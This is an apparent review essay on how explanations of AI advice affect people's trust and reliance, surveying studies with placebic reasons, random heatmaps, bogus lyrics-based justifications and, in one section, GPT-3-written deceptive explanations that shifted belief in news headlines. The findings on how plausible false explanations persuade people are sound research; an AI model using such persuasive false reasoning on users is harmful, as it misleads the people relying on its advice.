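*A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the experiment in China. Understandable reasons again increased trust, and openness had larger effects where officials had more discretion. Unlike in the original study, access to the algorithm mattered too. FORRT's online atlas of replications records the outcome as mixed, which seems fair. The benefit of understandable reasons has now appeared in two countries, but the idea that access alone does little for trust looks less secure.

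Access to an algorithm's code can matter to visa applicants even though few of them could make much of it. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024) offer a possible reason in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*. They found that merely believing an explanation is available can make people feel that they understand an algorithm, even if they never read the explanation. The belief makes them feel empowered, and the resulting illusion of understanding can lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds. If the same is true of public authorities' algorithms, a right to inspect the code could increase trust even if no one used it.

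Understandable reasons might also make people more accepting of a system partly by changing how they feel about it. Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, found that explanations increased public acceptance of algorithms, mostly by improving people's attitudes towards them. Changes in people's beliefs accounted for less of the increase, and worries about privacy persisted.

None of this shows that the trust was deserved. Suppose an applicant is given a clear reason and uses it to spot that the authority mixed up her file with someone else's. Her trust should fall, but an experiment that counts higher trust as success would record that as a failure.

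### A contradiction that few people seem to have used

People can hold a bad reason against a system only if they notice it is bad. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues gave 218 people a chance to notice bad reasons while rating six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's score for how well the applicant suited the job. Three scores were accurate, judging by the ratings of six psychology graduate students, and the other three were 40% too low.

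Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications had raised or lowered the score: work experience, type of education, final grade, Microsoft Office skills and English. For the inaccurate scores, the researchers had shifted the bars downwards as well, so that the chart contradicted the CV. One applicant had an above-average grade and fluent English, but the chart showed both lowering the score. Hunsicker and colleagues expected people to spot such contradictions and move further from the score.

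People did react to the inaccurate scores, with or without a chart.

| Average response | Accurate scores | Inaccurate scores |
|---|---|---|
| How unexpected the score was (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust in the algorithm (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Distance between the person's rating and the score (points out of 100) | 14.65 | 26.94 |

But people who saw a chart stayed closer to inaccurate scores than people who saw none (p = 0.003). This harmful effect was small, with a correlation of −0.17 between having a chart and distance from the inaccurate scores. The charts made no measurable difference when the scores were accurate. They also did not make the inaccurate scores seem more unexpected, although people who had charts felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale).

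People with and without charts reported almost identical trust in the algorithm after seeing inaccurate scores, even though those with charts followed the scores more closely. Schoeffer and colleagues insist on distinguishing trust from reliance, and here the trust ratings alone would not have revealed the increase in overreliance.

Hunsicker and colleagues think people trust inaccurate scores less because the scores violate their expectations. In their statistical model, the perceived unexpectedness of a score accounted for all of the drop in trust, but less than half of the extra distance people put between themselves and the score (5.32 of 12.29 points). The rest may reflect the difference between consciously distrusting a number and escaping its influence. A low score can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little even when they think it is wrong.

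This account calls for caution because participants reported how unexpected a score was and how much they trusted the algorithm at the same point, so either answer could have influenced the other. The researchers had also registered a different model in advance, and made expectations central to the model only while writing the paper. The comparison between people with and without charts doesn't depend on the later model, but it was exploratory.

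One likely reason the charts didn't work like the boxes on trees is that they took more effort to check. Anyone can see at a glance that a tree isn't part of a dog. To see that the bar for English was wrong, a participant had to return to the CV, find the applicant's language skills and compare them with the chart. The charts let people check the score, but may also have made them feel they no longer needed to. Hunsicker and colleagues asked whether people had expected the score but not whether they had expected the chart, so it's unclear how many saw the contradiction and followed the score anyway.

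### When distrust is a mistake

Nourani and colleagues point out that a highlight can seem senseless to people and still be faithful to the model. A model might recognise dogs by the grass behind them because the dogs in its training photographs were usually outdoors. A student who trusted that model less would be responding to a real fact about it. Whether trusting it less is a mistake depends on what the student is trying to judge.

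To judge how often the model was right on the 40 photographs, the student only has to count the correct answers. Grass is irrelevant to that count, so marking the model down for it is an error.

The answer can change for photographs the student hasn't seen. Suppose the model is 95% accurate when the backgrounds are typical, but does no better than a coin toss when they aren't. If *s* is the share of photographs with unusual backgrounds, then

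accuracy = 0.95 × (1 − *s*) + 0.5 × *s*.

The model's accuracy stays at 95% if none of the photographs have unusual backgrounds, but falls to 80% if a third of them do. Suppose a student watches the model get 38 out of 40 right, sees that it relies on grass, and predicts 80% accuracy. That prediction would be 15 points too low in the first setting and exactly right in the second. The melanoma classifier that surgical ink misled is a real system with this kind of weakness.

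This complicates the finding that the students underestimated the system. They predicted how it would perform on new photographs, but the system was simulated and never classified those photographs, so the researchers could compare the predictions only with its accuracy on the earlier ones. The new photographs came from the same collection, so there is good reason to expect similar performance. Even so, it was not foolish for a student to expect that a system relying on trees would eventually make mistakes.

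Forty photographs are also a fairly short record. With 38 of them right, a standard 95% confidence interval for long-run accuracy runs from about 84% to 99%. A person could reasonably let an explanation influence their estimate within that range. After thousands of results on similar photographs, the range would be so narrow that an explanation could hardly change the estimate.

All of this assumes that the highlight faithfully shows what the model used. If the model relied on the dog's ears but a faulty heatmap method highlighted the grass, the fault lies with the method. A person looking at the image can't tell whether the model or the heatmap method is at fault. This distinction didn't apply in the experiment, because the system had no workings for the boxes to represent.

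A person might instead want to know whether a particular answer is wrong. As in the doctor's arithmetic earlier, a senseless explanation helps with this only if it accompanies wrong answers more often than right ones. The students who saw senseless boxes saw them with every photograph, so the boxes could not help them pick out the mistakes. In the job experiment, the charts contradicted the CV only when the score was wrong. People should therefore have treated every contradiction as a warning, but on average those with charts moved closer to the wrong scores. So people lowered their opinion of a system when bad explanations couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and failed to use bad explanations that could. The tasks and measures were too different to conclude that people generally respond this way, but together the results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that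 users will spot errors by reading explanations.

There is some evidence that people can use a system's explanations to spot errors in its reasoning. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with the help of an AI system that presented evidence and, for some participants, a written explanation. When the explanation didn't match the evidence, participants commented that this helped them understand the system's reasoning. One wrote: "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." These are participants' own accounts, which are weaker evidence than if they had followed less wrong advice. But a mismatch between two texts about the same claim may be easier to notice than one between a bar chart and a CV.

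Sometimes the recipient's expectations are wrong. Hunsicker and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system can correctly contradict a mistaken belief, although their experiment didn't include such cases. For example, a recruiter might be convinced that school grades predict success in a sales job. If grades don't predict it, an accurate system will give them little weight. Its explanation will then make no sense to her, and she will make worse decisions if she rejects its advice for that reason. The online workers who couldn't understand the robot's numbers, by contrast, had no reason to think better or worse of the robot because of them.

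Someone could test whether the recruiter's distrust is justified by comparing the system's accuracy when its explanation seems senseless to her with its accuracy in other cases. If the system is right 90% of the time in both, her distrust is a mistake. If it is right 60% of the time when the explanation seems senseless and 95% of the time otherwise, her distrust is a useful warning, and she should look again at those cases. She still shouldn't reject the advice automatically, since most of it would be right.

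That comparison can't reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in the existing cases. If a model seems to recognise dogs by the grass around them, someone would have to test it on photographs of dogs in kitchens and cats on lawns.

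## What empty, random and false explanations do to trust

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but no content, so it gives people even less to object to than the robot's unlabelled numbers did. Researchers have used empty reasons, random highlights and invented arguments to separate the effect of what an explanation contains from the effect of simply having one.

### Cutting in at the copier

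The idea is older than AI advice. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes an experiment at a New York university. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine and asked to go first, with either 5 or 20 pages. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The researchers called the favour small if the person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and large if the person had fewer.

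| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script. If a small favour comes with a reason, they agree without considering the reason. When the favour is more demanding, they do consider it, and an empty reason no longer works.

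The effect of the empty reason rests on a difference of five people, between 9 and 14 out of 15. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) estimates from the study's figures that an empty reason had 33 percentage points more effect on small favours than on large ones, with a standard error of 19, so chance could plausibly account for the gap. The design also has problems. One of the two experimenters knew the hypotheses, and the size of the favour depended partly on how many pages people had brought with them.

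*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) was a partial replication. In two of its studies, with 42 and 96 people, the original result did not reappear. In another, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the usual one that any reason will do. In the original study, 20 of the 40 people who heard the empty reason refused, counting both small and large favours.

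Letting a stranger use a copier also differs from taking advice. It's a favour, so there is no right or wrong answer, and even an empty reason may seem polite.

### A diet app with nothing to say

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock phone app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose 4–6 kg and whose least favorite food was salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

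Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as a request to enter age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The other ten saw real explanations, which described how the app used these details to calculate calories and how certain each recommendation was.

Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people did in each of the other groups. Two people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw placebic explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Eight of the ten people who saw placebic explanations agreed that the explanations made it easier to understand how the algorithm worked.

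Eiband and colleagues gave only descriptive results because the groups were so small. If explanations had no effect, a difference of four people in one group of ten and none in the other would still occur by chance about 9% of the time. Groups of ten are also too small to show that placebic and real explanations work equally well. Six people with real explanations *strongly* agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three who had placebic ones.

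The placebic text also had some content. It told people they would reach the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is empty, but the promise of the best result is not, and people without explanations never saw it. Most people who chose the salad after real explanations seem to have read them, because they cited the system's high certainty. The equal counts could therefore reflect different reasons for choosing the same lunch. And because some of the mother's wishes favored the salad and others counted against it, choosing it was not clearly a mistake. The study therefore measured how much people relied on the advice, but not whether they relied on it too much.

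Later results are mixed on how far the effect carries over to machines. *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022) describes a study of hundreds of people who answered once alone and again after seeing AI advice. They changed their answers more when the advice came with an explanation, and the explanation didn't necessarily have to be good. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews earlier work on placebic explanations, including a study in which these explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In two other studies it describes, they had an effect only when people attributed them to a human, increasing trust in one study and making content moderation seem less biased in the other.

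### Verdicts on health claims

If an explanation can persuade people just by looking like a reason, advice with a bad explanation should persuade more people than advice with none. Sergeeva and colleagues compared the two in a study where people rated ten health statements from −10 (certainly incorrect) to 10 (certainly correct) before and after seeing an AI system's verdict.

One group saw only the verdict. A second also saw a deliberately bad explanation, which was vague, supported a different conclusion or was about something irrelevant, such as cats when the statement was about humans. The third saw a plausible explanation, which ChatGPT had written to support whichever verdict the researchers needed.

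| Average over the ten statements | Verdict only | Bad explanation | Plausible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the verdict | 57.5% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| Changed their mind about whether the statement was true | 24.3% | 24.9% | 35.2% |

Many people followed advice that came with a bad explanation, but about as many would have followed the verdict alone. The study therefore counts against the idea that an explanation only needs the right form to persuade people, though the number who followed the advice can look like support for it.

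However, the average may hide opposite effects. On one statement, the share of people who moved towards the verdict was 12 percentage points lower with a bad explanation than without one, and on another it was 13 points higher. A vague explanation might work like a placebo while one about cats puts people off, but Sergeeva and colleagues grouped the two kinds together.

Many people noticed the poor quality and followed the advice anyway. In written comments at the end, 42% of those who saw bad explanations criticised the quality of the advice. On one statement, 79% of the same group had moved towards the verdict, so at least a fifth of them did both.

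The verdict was wrong for five statements, and plausible explanations did the most harm there. Before any advice, the majority in each group was right about three of the five. Wrong verdicts without an explanation overturned none of these majorities, those with bad explanations overturned one, and those with plausible explanations overturned all three. However, participants lost nothing by being wrong, and they might have been more careful with a decision about their own health.

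### Random words and invented reasons

In the master's thesis *Trust in automated decision making*, Papenmeier (2019) warned that if people are as mindless about AI explanations as they were in the copier experiment, untruthful explanations are more dangerous than researchers had assumed. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) report the resulting experiment, which produced 286 usable responses, in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*.

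Participants decided whether each of 15 tweets was offensive. They then judged the same tweets again, described to them as "very similar" ones, with labels from an AI classifier. Depending on the group, the classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some people saw highlights on the four words that had most influenced each label, some saw highlights on four random words, and others saw no highlights. To check that the influential words had been correctly identified, the researchers gave the classifiers only those four words. The labels stayed the same at least 97% of the time, compared with about three-quarters of the time for random words.

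| Average trust score | Truthful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right 97% of the time | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Classifier right 76% of the time | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Classifier right 3% of the time | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

No kind of highlight raised trust at any level of accuracy, so there was no placebo effect. Random highlights lowered trust more than truthful ones did, but only when the classifier was right 76% of the time. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that three or four mistakes in 15 tweets made people pay more attention to what the classifier was doing.

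Participants' behaviour did not match their questionnaire answers. The 97% classifier occasionally mislabelled a tweet that a participant had first judged correctly. Participants then switched to the wrong label 36% of the time if they saw truthful highlights, 17% with random highlights and 6% with none. The group with no highlights had reported the most trust but was the least likely to follow the classifier into a mistake, and truthful highlights seem to have increased overreliance. These percentages are unreliable because each group had only about 32 people and the classifier gave each person roughly one chance to go wrong. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous.

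The experiment also can't separate the effect of faithfulness from that of plausibility. The words that influence an offensive-language detector are presumably often insults, so the truthful highlights would also have made sense to people. Nobody saw highlights that looked sensible but misrepresented the classifier.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) came closer to that case in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, which tested what they call bogus explanations. These sound plausible but have no connection to the model. The researchers asked 80 people whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last in the contest. Everyone then saw predictions from a supposed AI system, fixed to be right half the time. Half the participants also read an explanation of each prediction, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

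Seven of the 40 people given bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 given none. The difference was not statistically significant, and both groups switched on 8% of the occasions when the AI disagreed with them, so this doesn't show that the explanations put people off. The people with explanations also had less reason to switch, because they had spent longer on the task and done better at it (70% correct against 63%) before they saw any advice.

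The same people reported slightly more trust in the AI, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2, although only 31 people completed that questionnaire. No participant remarked that some explanations praised the singer's delivery or the tempo, even though the researchers had told them that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics.

Spillner and colleagues think people may have become attached to their answers because they committed to them first. That can't be the only reason, because the people rating health statements also answered first, and about a quarter of them changed their minds after a verdict with no explanation. Perhaps people felt surer of what they heard than of their medical knowledge.

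### False explanations that hold together

Bogus explanations could be wrong about the model even when the prediction they supported was right. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that were wrong about the world. The researchers had GPT-3, an early language model, complete the sentences "This is true because" and "This is false because" for news headlines, then selected one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines.

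The 589 participants each judged 20 headlines. They rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI verdict that might be honest or deceptive, and could then revise their rating. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either the verdicts alone or the verdicts with explanations.

A deceptive verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. As with the health statements, a convincing explanation made wrong advice more persuasive, but the effect of the verdict alone was more than twice the additional effect of the explanation.

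Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though they had not registered this comparison in advance. They think the reason may be that falsehoods are more novel and emotional. Another possibility is that people started out mostly right, so honest explanations had less to change. For example, someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point if the AI correctly calls it true, but can move down by three if the AI calls it false.

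Their most interesting result concerns whether an explanation was logically valid, meaning that the verdict would have to be correct if the explanation were true. For example, "no planes flew on Tuesday" would, if true, show that a headline about a plane crash that day was false. "Plane crashes are rare" is true but would not show this. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid (p = 0.02), which suggests that some of them noticed that the reason didn't support the verdict. For true headlines the difference was not significant, and the estimate leaned towards invalid explanations lowering belief more.

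Danry and colleagues see this as a reason to teach people logic, which seems premature because each headline had only one deceptive explanation. The valid and invalid explanations therefore belonged to different headlines, and some headlines may have been harder to believe. To isolate the effect of logic, researchers would need to write both a valid and an invalid explanation for the same headline.

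Trust in the AI made people more susceptible to deceptive verdicts given without explanations, but it did not measurably increase the extra effect of the explanations. Sergeeva and colleagues similarly found a weak link between people's trust and how far they changed their ratings, and it was weakest when the explanations were plausible. They suggest that people judge the argument when they are given a good one, and otherwise rely on the system's reputation. If so, people do pay attention to what explanations say, but this doesn't protect them when they can't tell that an argument is false.

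### When content seems to matter

These experiments may disagree partly because random and false explanations contain something that could be wrong, while empty ones don't. But none of the experiments compared empty, random and convincing false explanations in the same task. Researchers have tested some of the other possible reasons for the disagreement more thoroughly than others.

| Possible influence | Did researchers vary it? | Result |
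|---|---|---|
| Cost of saying yes | Partly, in the copier experiment | The empty reason worked only for small favours, on weak evidence |
| The system's accuracy | Yes, in Papenmeier and colleagues and *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* | Content mattered more when the system made noticeable mistakes, but not when it was almost always wrong |
| How visible the flaw is | Roughly, in Sergeeva and colleagues | Wrong verdicts persuaded more people when the flaw was hidden |
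| Prior knowledge | No, Danry and colleagues only asked people about it | People who called themselves knowledgeable were more easily misled about false headlines |
| Stakes | No | Unknown |

The evidence on accuracy is the most direct, but the content of an explanation can matter even when a system rarely makes mistakes. In Nourani and colleagues' experiment, the students who saw boxes on trees marked down even a system that was right 95% of the time. That flaw was obvious, so perhaps a system's mistakes matter mainly when the flaw in its explanation takes some effort to see. This is a guess, because no experiment varied both how often the system was wrong and how obvious the flaw was.

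At the copier, a large favour gave people a reason to think because agreeing to it was inconvenient. This effect may not carry over to AI advice, and could even reverse, because agreeing with the advice is usually easy and checking it takes effort. A harder task might therefore make people *less* likely to examine the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) report that they were surprised by how little time many participants in their online experiment spent on the explanations.

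The result on prior knowledge is hard to interpret. Danry and colleagues asked people how much they knew about a topic after showing them the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made some of them feel more knowledgeable. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as another possible cause. Actual knowledge could still protect people. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who know the answer can check a solution without any explanation, though this too relies on self-reported knowledge.

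The largest gap in these experiments is the lack of high stakes, since participants had little to lose from a bad lunch plan or a wrong guess about Eurovision. Eiband and colleagues proposed testing placebic explanations on high-risk medical decisions. A dermatologist would probably notice an empty explanation, but a false report of an irregular pigment network would be harder to dismiss. Higher stakes would help only if they made her look at the mole again.

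## Whether meaningful explanations lead to better decisions

To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers need a task with known answers, such as guessing someone's age from a photograph. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, gave this task to 1,058 people online and varied the quality of the heatmaps shown with an AI system's guesses.

### Guessing ages from faces

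The system was about as good at the task as people were, and the two often disagreed, so each could help correct the other's mistakes. Some participants saw only a face. Others also saw the system's guess, and some of these saw a heatmap as well, with a short guide to reading it.

The researchers used three kinds of heatmap. Faithful heatmaps came from the system that made the guesses. They mostly highlighted the area around the eyes and lines on the face, and to a lesser extent the mouth and nose. Misleading heatmaps came from a second system, which the researchers trained on photographs whose background brightness varied with the person's age. This system learned to use the background, so its heatmaps often highlighted walls as well as faces. Random heatmaps were blobs of colour near the edge of the picture, unrelated to any system. All three kinds accompanied guesses from the first system,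 so the advice was equally good in every group.

| What people saw | Average error in years (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Face only | 10.0 (9.4–10.5) |
| Face and the system's guess | 8.4 (7.8–9.0) |
| The same, with a faithful heatmap | 8.0 (7.5–8.5) |
| The same, with a misleading heatmap | 8.5 (8.0–9.1) |
| The same, with a random heatmap | 8.7 (8.1–9.2) |
| The system's guess, with no person involved | 8.5 (8.3–8.7) |

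Seeing the system's guess reduced people's average error by more than a year and a half. None of the heatmaps reduced it significantly further. The three heatmap groups ranked in the expected order, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about a year or more, so a faithful heatmap might still reduce error by a few months. People without a heatmap did just as well (an average error of 8.0 years) when the researchers introduced the system as a fallible teammate called Pat.

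Chu and colleagues found that bad heatmaps didn't significantly reduce reliance either, measured by how close people's guesses were to the system's. People rated the random heatmaps 4.71 out of 7 for how understandable and reasonable they were, compared with 5.37 for the faithful ones. One participant thought the system was poor at recognising faces but went along with it because "the ages sound mostly correct".

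The students who saw boxes on trees in Nourani and colleagues' experiment were much less forgiving, but they already knew whether each photograph showed a dog. Someone guessing a stranger's age sees a plausible number but cannot check it.

Even a faithful heatmap may not have told people much they didn't know, since most people would look for wrinkles around the eyes anyway. They also spent very little time on the heatmaps, taking 5.9 seconds per face, compared with 5.2 when they saw only the system's guess. General advice about the task seems to have been more useful. Another group saw sample heatmaps and read which parts of a face matter most, but never saw the system's guesses. This reduced their average error by 1.2 years, compared with 1.8 years for people who saw the guesses.

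### Reasons written by people

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations written by people, which should have been much easier to use than heatmaps.

Earlier studies had often reported that explanations improved decisions. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI systems in these studies were usually much more accurate than the participants. In one study, people alone identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, people helped by the system 75%, and the system alone 87%. People in such a study can improve just by following the system more often, and would do even better by always following it.

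Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. The researchers paid people for each correct answer and told them after each answer whether it was right. Everyone who received the system's recommendation also saw how confident it was.

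For the reviews, one researcher picked out a short, convincing phrase supporting each verdict. For the law school questions, the researchers shortened a test-preparation book's explanations to at most two sentences. The book explained only the correct answers, so the researchers wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same style.

On all three tasks, people did better with the system's help than either they or the system did alone. For the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the system's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw the system's own highlights. People didn't do significantly better with human-written explanations than with the confidence score on the law school questions, or than with the system's own highlights on the reviews.

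The averages combine two effects that roughly cancelled out. Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right. When the system was wrong, the explanations made people less accurate on the beer reviews and law school questions, but more accurate on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest the book reviews differed because most people could spot the system's mistakes on them and may have learned to rely on it less.

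These explanations could hardly help people tell right advice from wrong, because the researchers wrote a good argument for whatever the system recommended. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that an explanation only has to make sense to people to improve their decisions. It is not a good test of explanations that make sense and also reflect how the system reached its recommendation.

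The confidence score did help distinguish right advice from wrong. In each set of 50 reviews, the system was right on 24 of the 25 with higher confidence scores, but on only 18 of the other 25. A percentage explains little, but people could use it to decide which reviews to read more carefully.

People still preferred the human-written explanations. The researchers showed some participants an argument for the system's answer and, when its confidence was low, an argument for the next most likely answer too. For the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw human-written explanations in this format found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. The figures were 65% and 49% for the book reviews, and 63% and 45% for the law school questions.

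In 2020, Bansal and colleagues could not find an automated method that wrote reasonable explanations for the law school questions. Within three years, Sergeeva and colleagues were using ChatGPT to write plausible support for any verdict they needed, so it no longer takes an expert to write a good argument for a wrong answer.

### People did better with explanations, but liked the wrong ones

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* that explanations improved decisions. They showed 102 people photographs of 24 meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given percentage of each meal's nutrients. A simulated AI system gave the right answer 75% of the time.

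In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who decided alone were right 46% of the time. Those who saw the system's recommendations were right 68% of the time, and those who also saw explanations reached 74% (p = 0.02). This is some of the clearest evidence in favour of explanations, but people could have scored 75% by always following the system. The result is also less certain than the p-value suggests, because only 19 people saw recommendations without explanations, against 65 who saw both, and the test appears to have treated their 2,016 answers as independent. However, the researchers report the same main results from a repeat of the experiment with almost the same set-up.

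The 65 people saw two kinds of explanation, each for half the meals. One was four photographs of meals that the system classed as similar, and the other was a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the recommendation was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the recommendation was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the system (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
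| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

People followed wrong recommendations 37% of the time when the explanation showed similar meals and 52% of the time when it showed ingredients. Yet they preferred the ingredient explanations, more often called them helpful, and trusted the system more when they saw them. Choosing the explanation people preferred would therefore have led to more overreliance.

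The photographs may have worked better because they made some of the system's mistakes easy to see. In one case, the system mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce and showed pictures of fries beside the churros. With a list of ingredients, people also had to work out how much fat each ingredient contributed.

Researchers often test explanations with a stand-in for the real decision, such as asking people to predict what the system will recommend. Buçinca and colleagues gave this task to another 183 people, using the same meals and similar explanations. They predicted the recommendations equally well with both kinds of explanation (64%), and 62% preferred the explanations that showed similar meals. The prediction task therefore didn't reveal the difference in how well people caught mistakes, and it reversed which kind of explanation they preferred.

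Buçinca and colleagues think this happened because people have to study the explanation to predict a system's output, but can ignore it when judging a meal. They also asked 11 people to think aloud while making the real decisions, and eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as people doing the stand-in task had. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

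### Understanding a system and correcting it

If explanations help people by showing them how a system works, the people who understand the system best should be best at catching its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in a New York neighbourhood.

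Everyone who had a model's help saw the same predictions, but only some people also saw the formula behind them. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. The two-feature formula was about as simple as a useful model can be. It started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

In the first experiment, people who saw this short formula were the best at predicting the model's estimates. But on ordinary flats, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with its workings hidden. Following it more closely would have helped, since the model's estimates were usually better than their own.

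The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced the two extra bathrooms at $700,000, which is far too much for a flat that size. People who could see the formula had the information they needed to spot the problem, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't see it. The same happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices typical of the whole country.

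In the third experiment, people estimated the price of every flat before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula did no worse than the others. In the fourth, everyone saw the model first, and those who could see the formula again did worse. That difference disappeared when an on-screen message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably distracted people from the flat itself. They also considered whether people had anchored on a high price. In the first two experiments, participants had to predict the model's price before giving their own, so those who understood the formula had just entered an inflated figure. Anchoring may have contributed, but the problem remained in the fourth experiment, which dropped that step.

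These results depend on very few flats. The one with three bathrooms was invented, so it had no true price, although people without a model valued it at less than the model did. The researchers paid a flat fee, so participants earned nothing extra for looking closely. Still, the experiments show that understanding a model isn't enough to catch its mistakes, because people also have to notice that the case is odd.

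Producing that understanding is also hard. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) measured how well students could predict a model's output before and after they saw explanations. (Mohit Bansal is a different researcher from Gagan Bansal, who led the experiments with reviews.) Some models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and others predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The models were wrong in half the cases, so students couldn't do well just by giving the correct answer.

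Only two of the five types of explanation clearly helped. A list of feature weights raised people's accuracy in predicting the income model by 11 percentage points, from about 71%. A comparison with a similar known case raised their accuracy in predicting how a model would react to a changed input by 10 points, from about 63%. Hase and Bansal made twenty such comparisons, so about one would have looked significant by chance. But only 32 students took part, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller benefits.

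Students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model had produced its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. An explanation that combined several methods received some of the highest ratings, but didn't clearly help students predict the model's output.

More recent work shows that people can easily feel they understand a system when they don't. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire on how predictable a system seems, with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They gave it to 200 people who had tried to predict how a program would classify the sentiment of sentences. Some people saw a heatmap of how much each word had contributed, and others saw the same information in a bar chart. People who saw heatmaps found the system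 more predictable, but they were no better at predicting its classifications than people who saw bar charts.

When the researchers added random noise to the scores the program gave to words, people's predictions got worse, but they found the program just as predictable. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own sense of whether a sentence was positive and mistook this for understanding the program. Once the researchers accounted for other factors, including trust, finding the program more predictable was associated with slightly better predictions. Higher trust was associated with worse predictions.

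### Making mistakes cheaper to find

By the early 2020s, many researchers had concluded that explanations failed to reduce overreliance on AI, or made it worse, unless something forced people to stop and think. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued instead that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain, and that most explanations in earlier experiments had hardly made checking easier.

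A simple calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose advice is right in a share *p* of cases, a correct answer is worth *v* to the person, and a check that costs *c* in effort always reveals the correct answer. Checking is worthwhile only if

(1 − *p*) × *v* > *c*.

If the advice is right 80% of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking the advice adds at most 10 cents to expected earnings. An explanation can reduce overreliance by making checking easy enough to be worth doing for that amount. In one earlier experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed the calories in each ingredient. Checking every ingredient was about as much work as estimating the whole meal, so people had little reason to do it.

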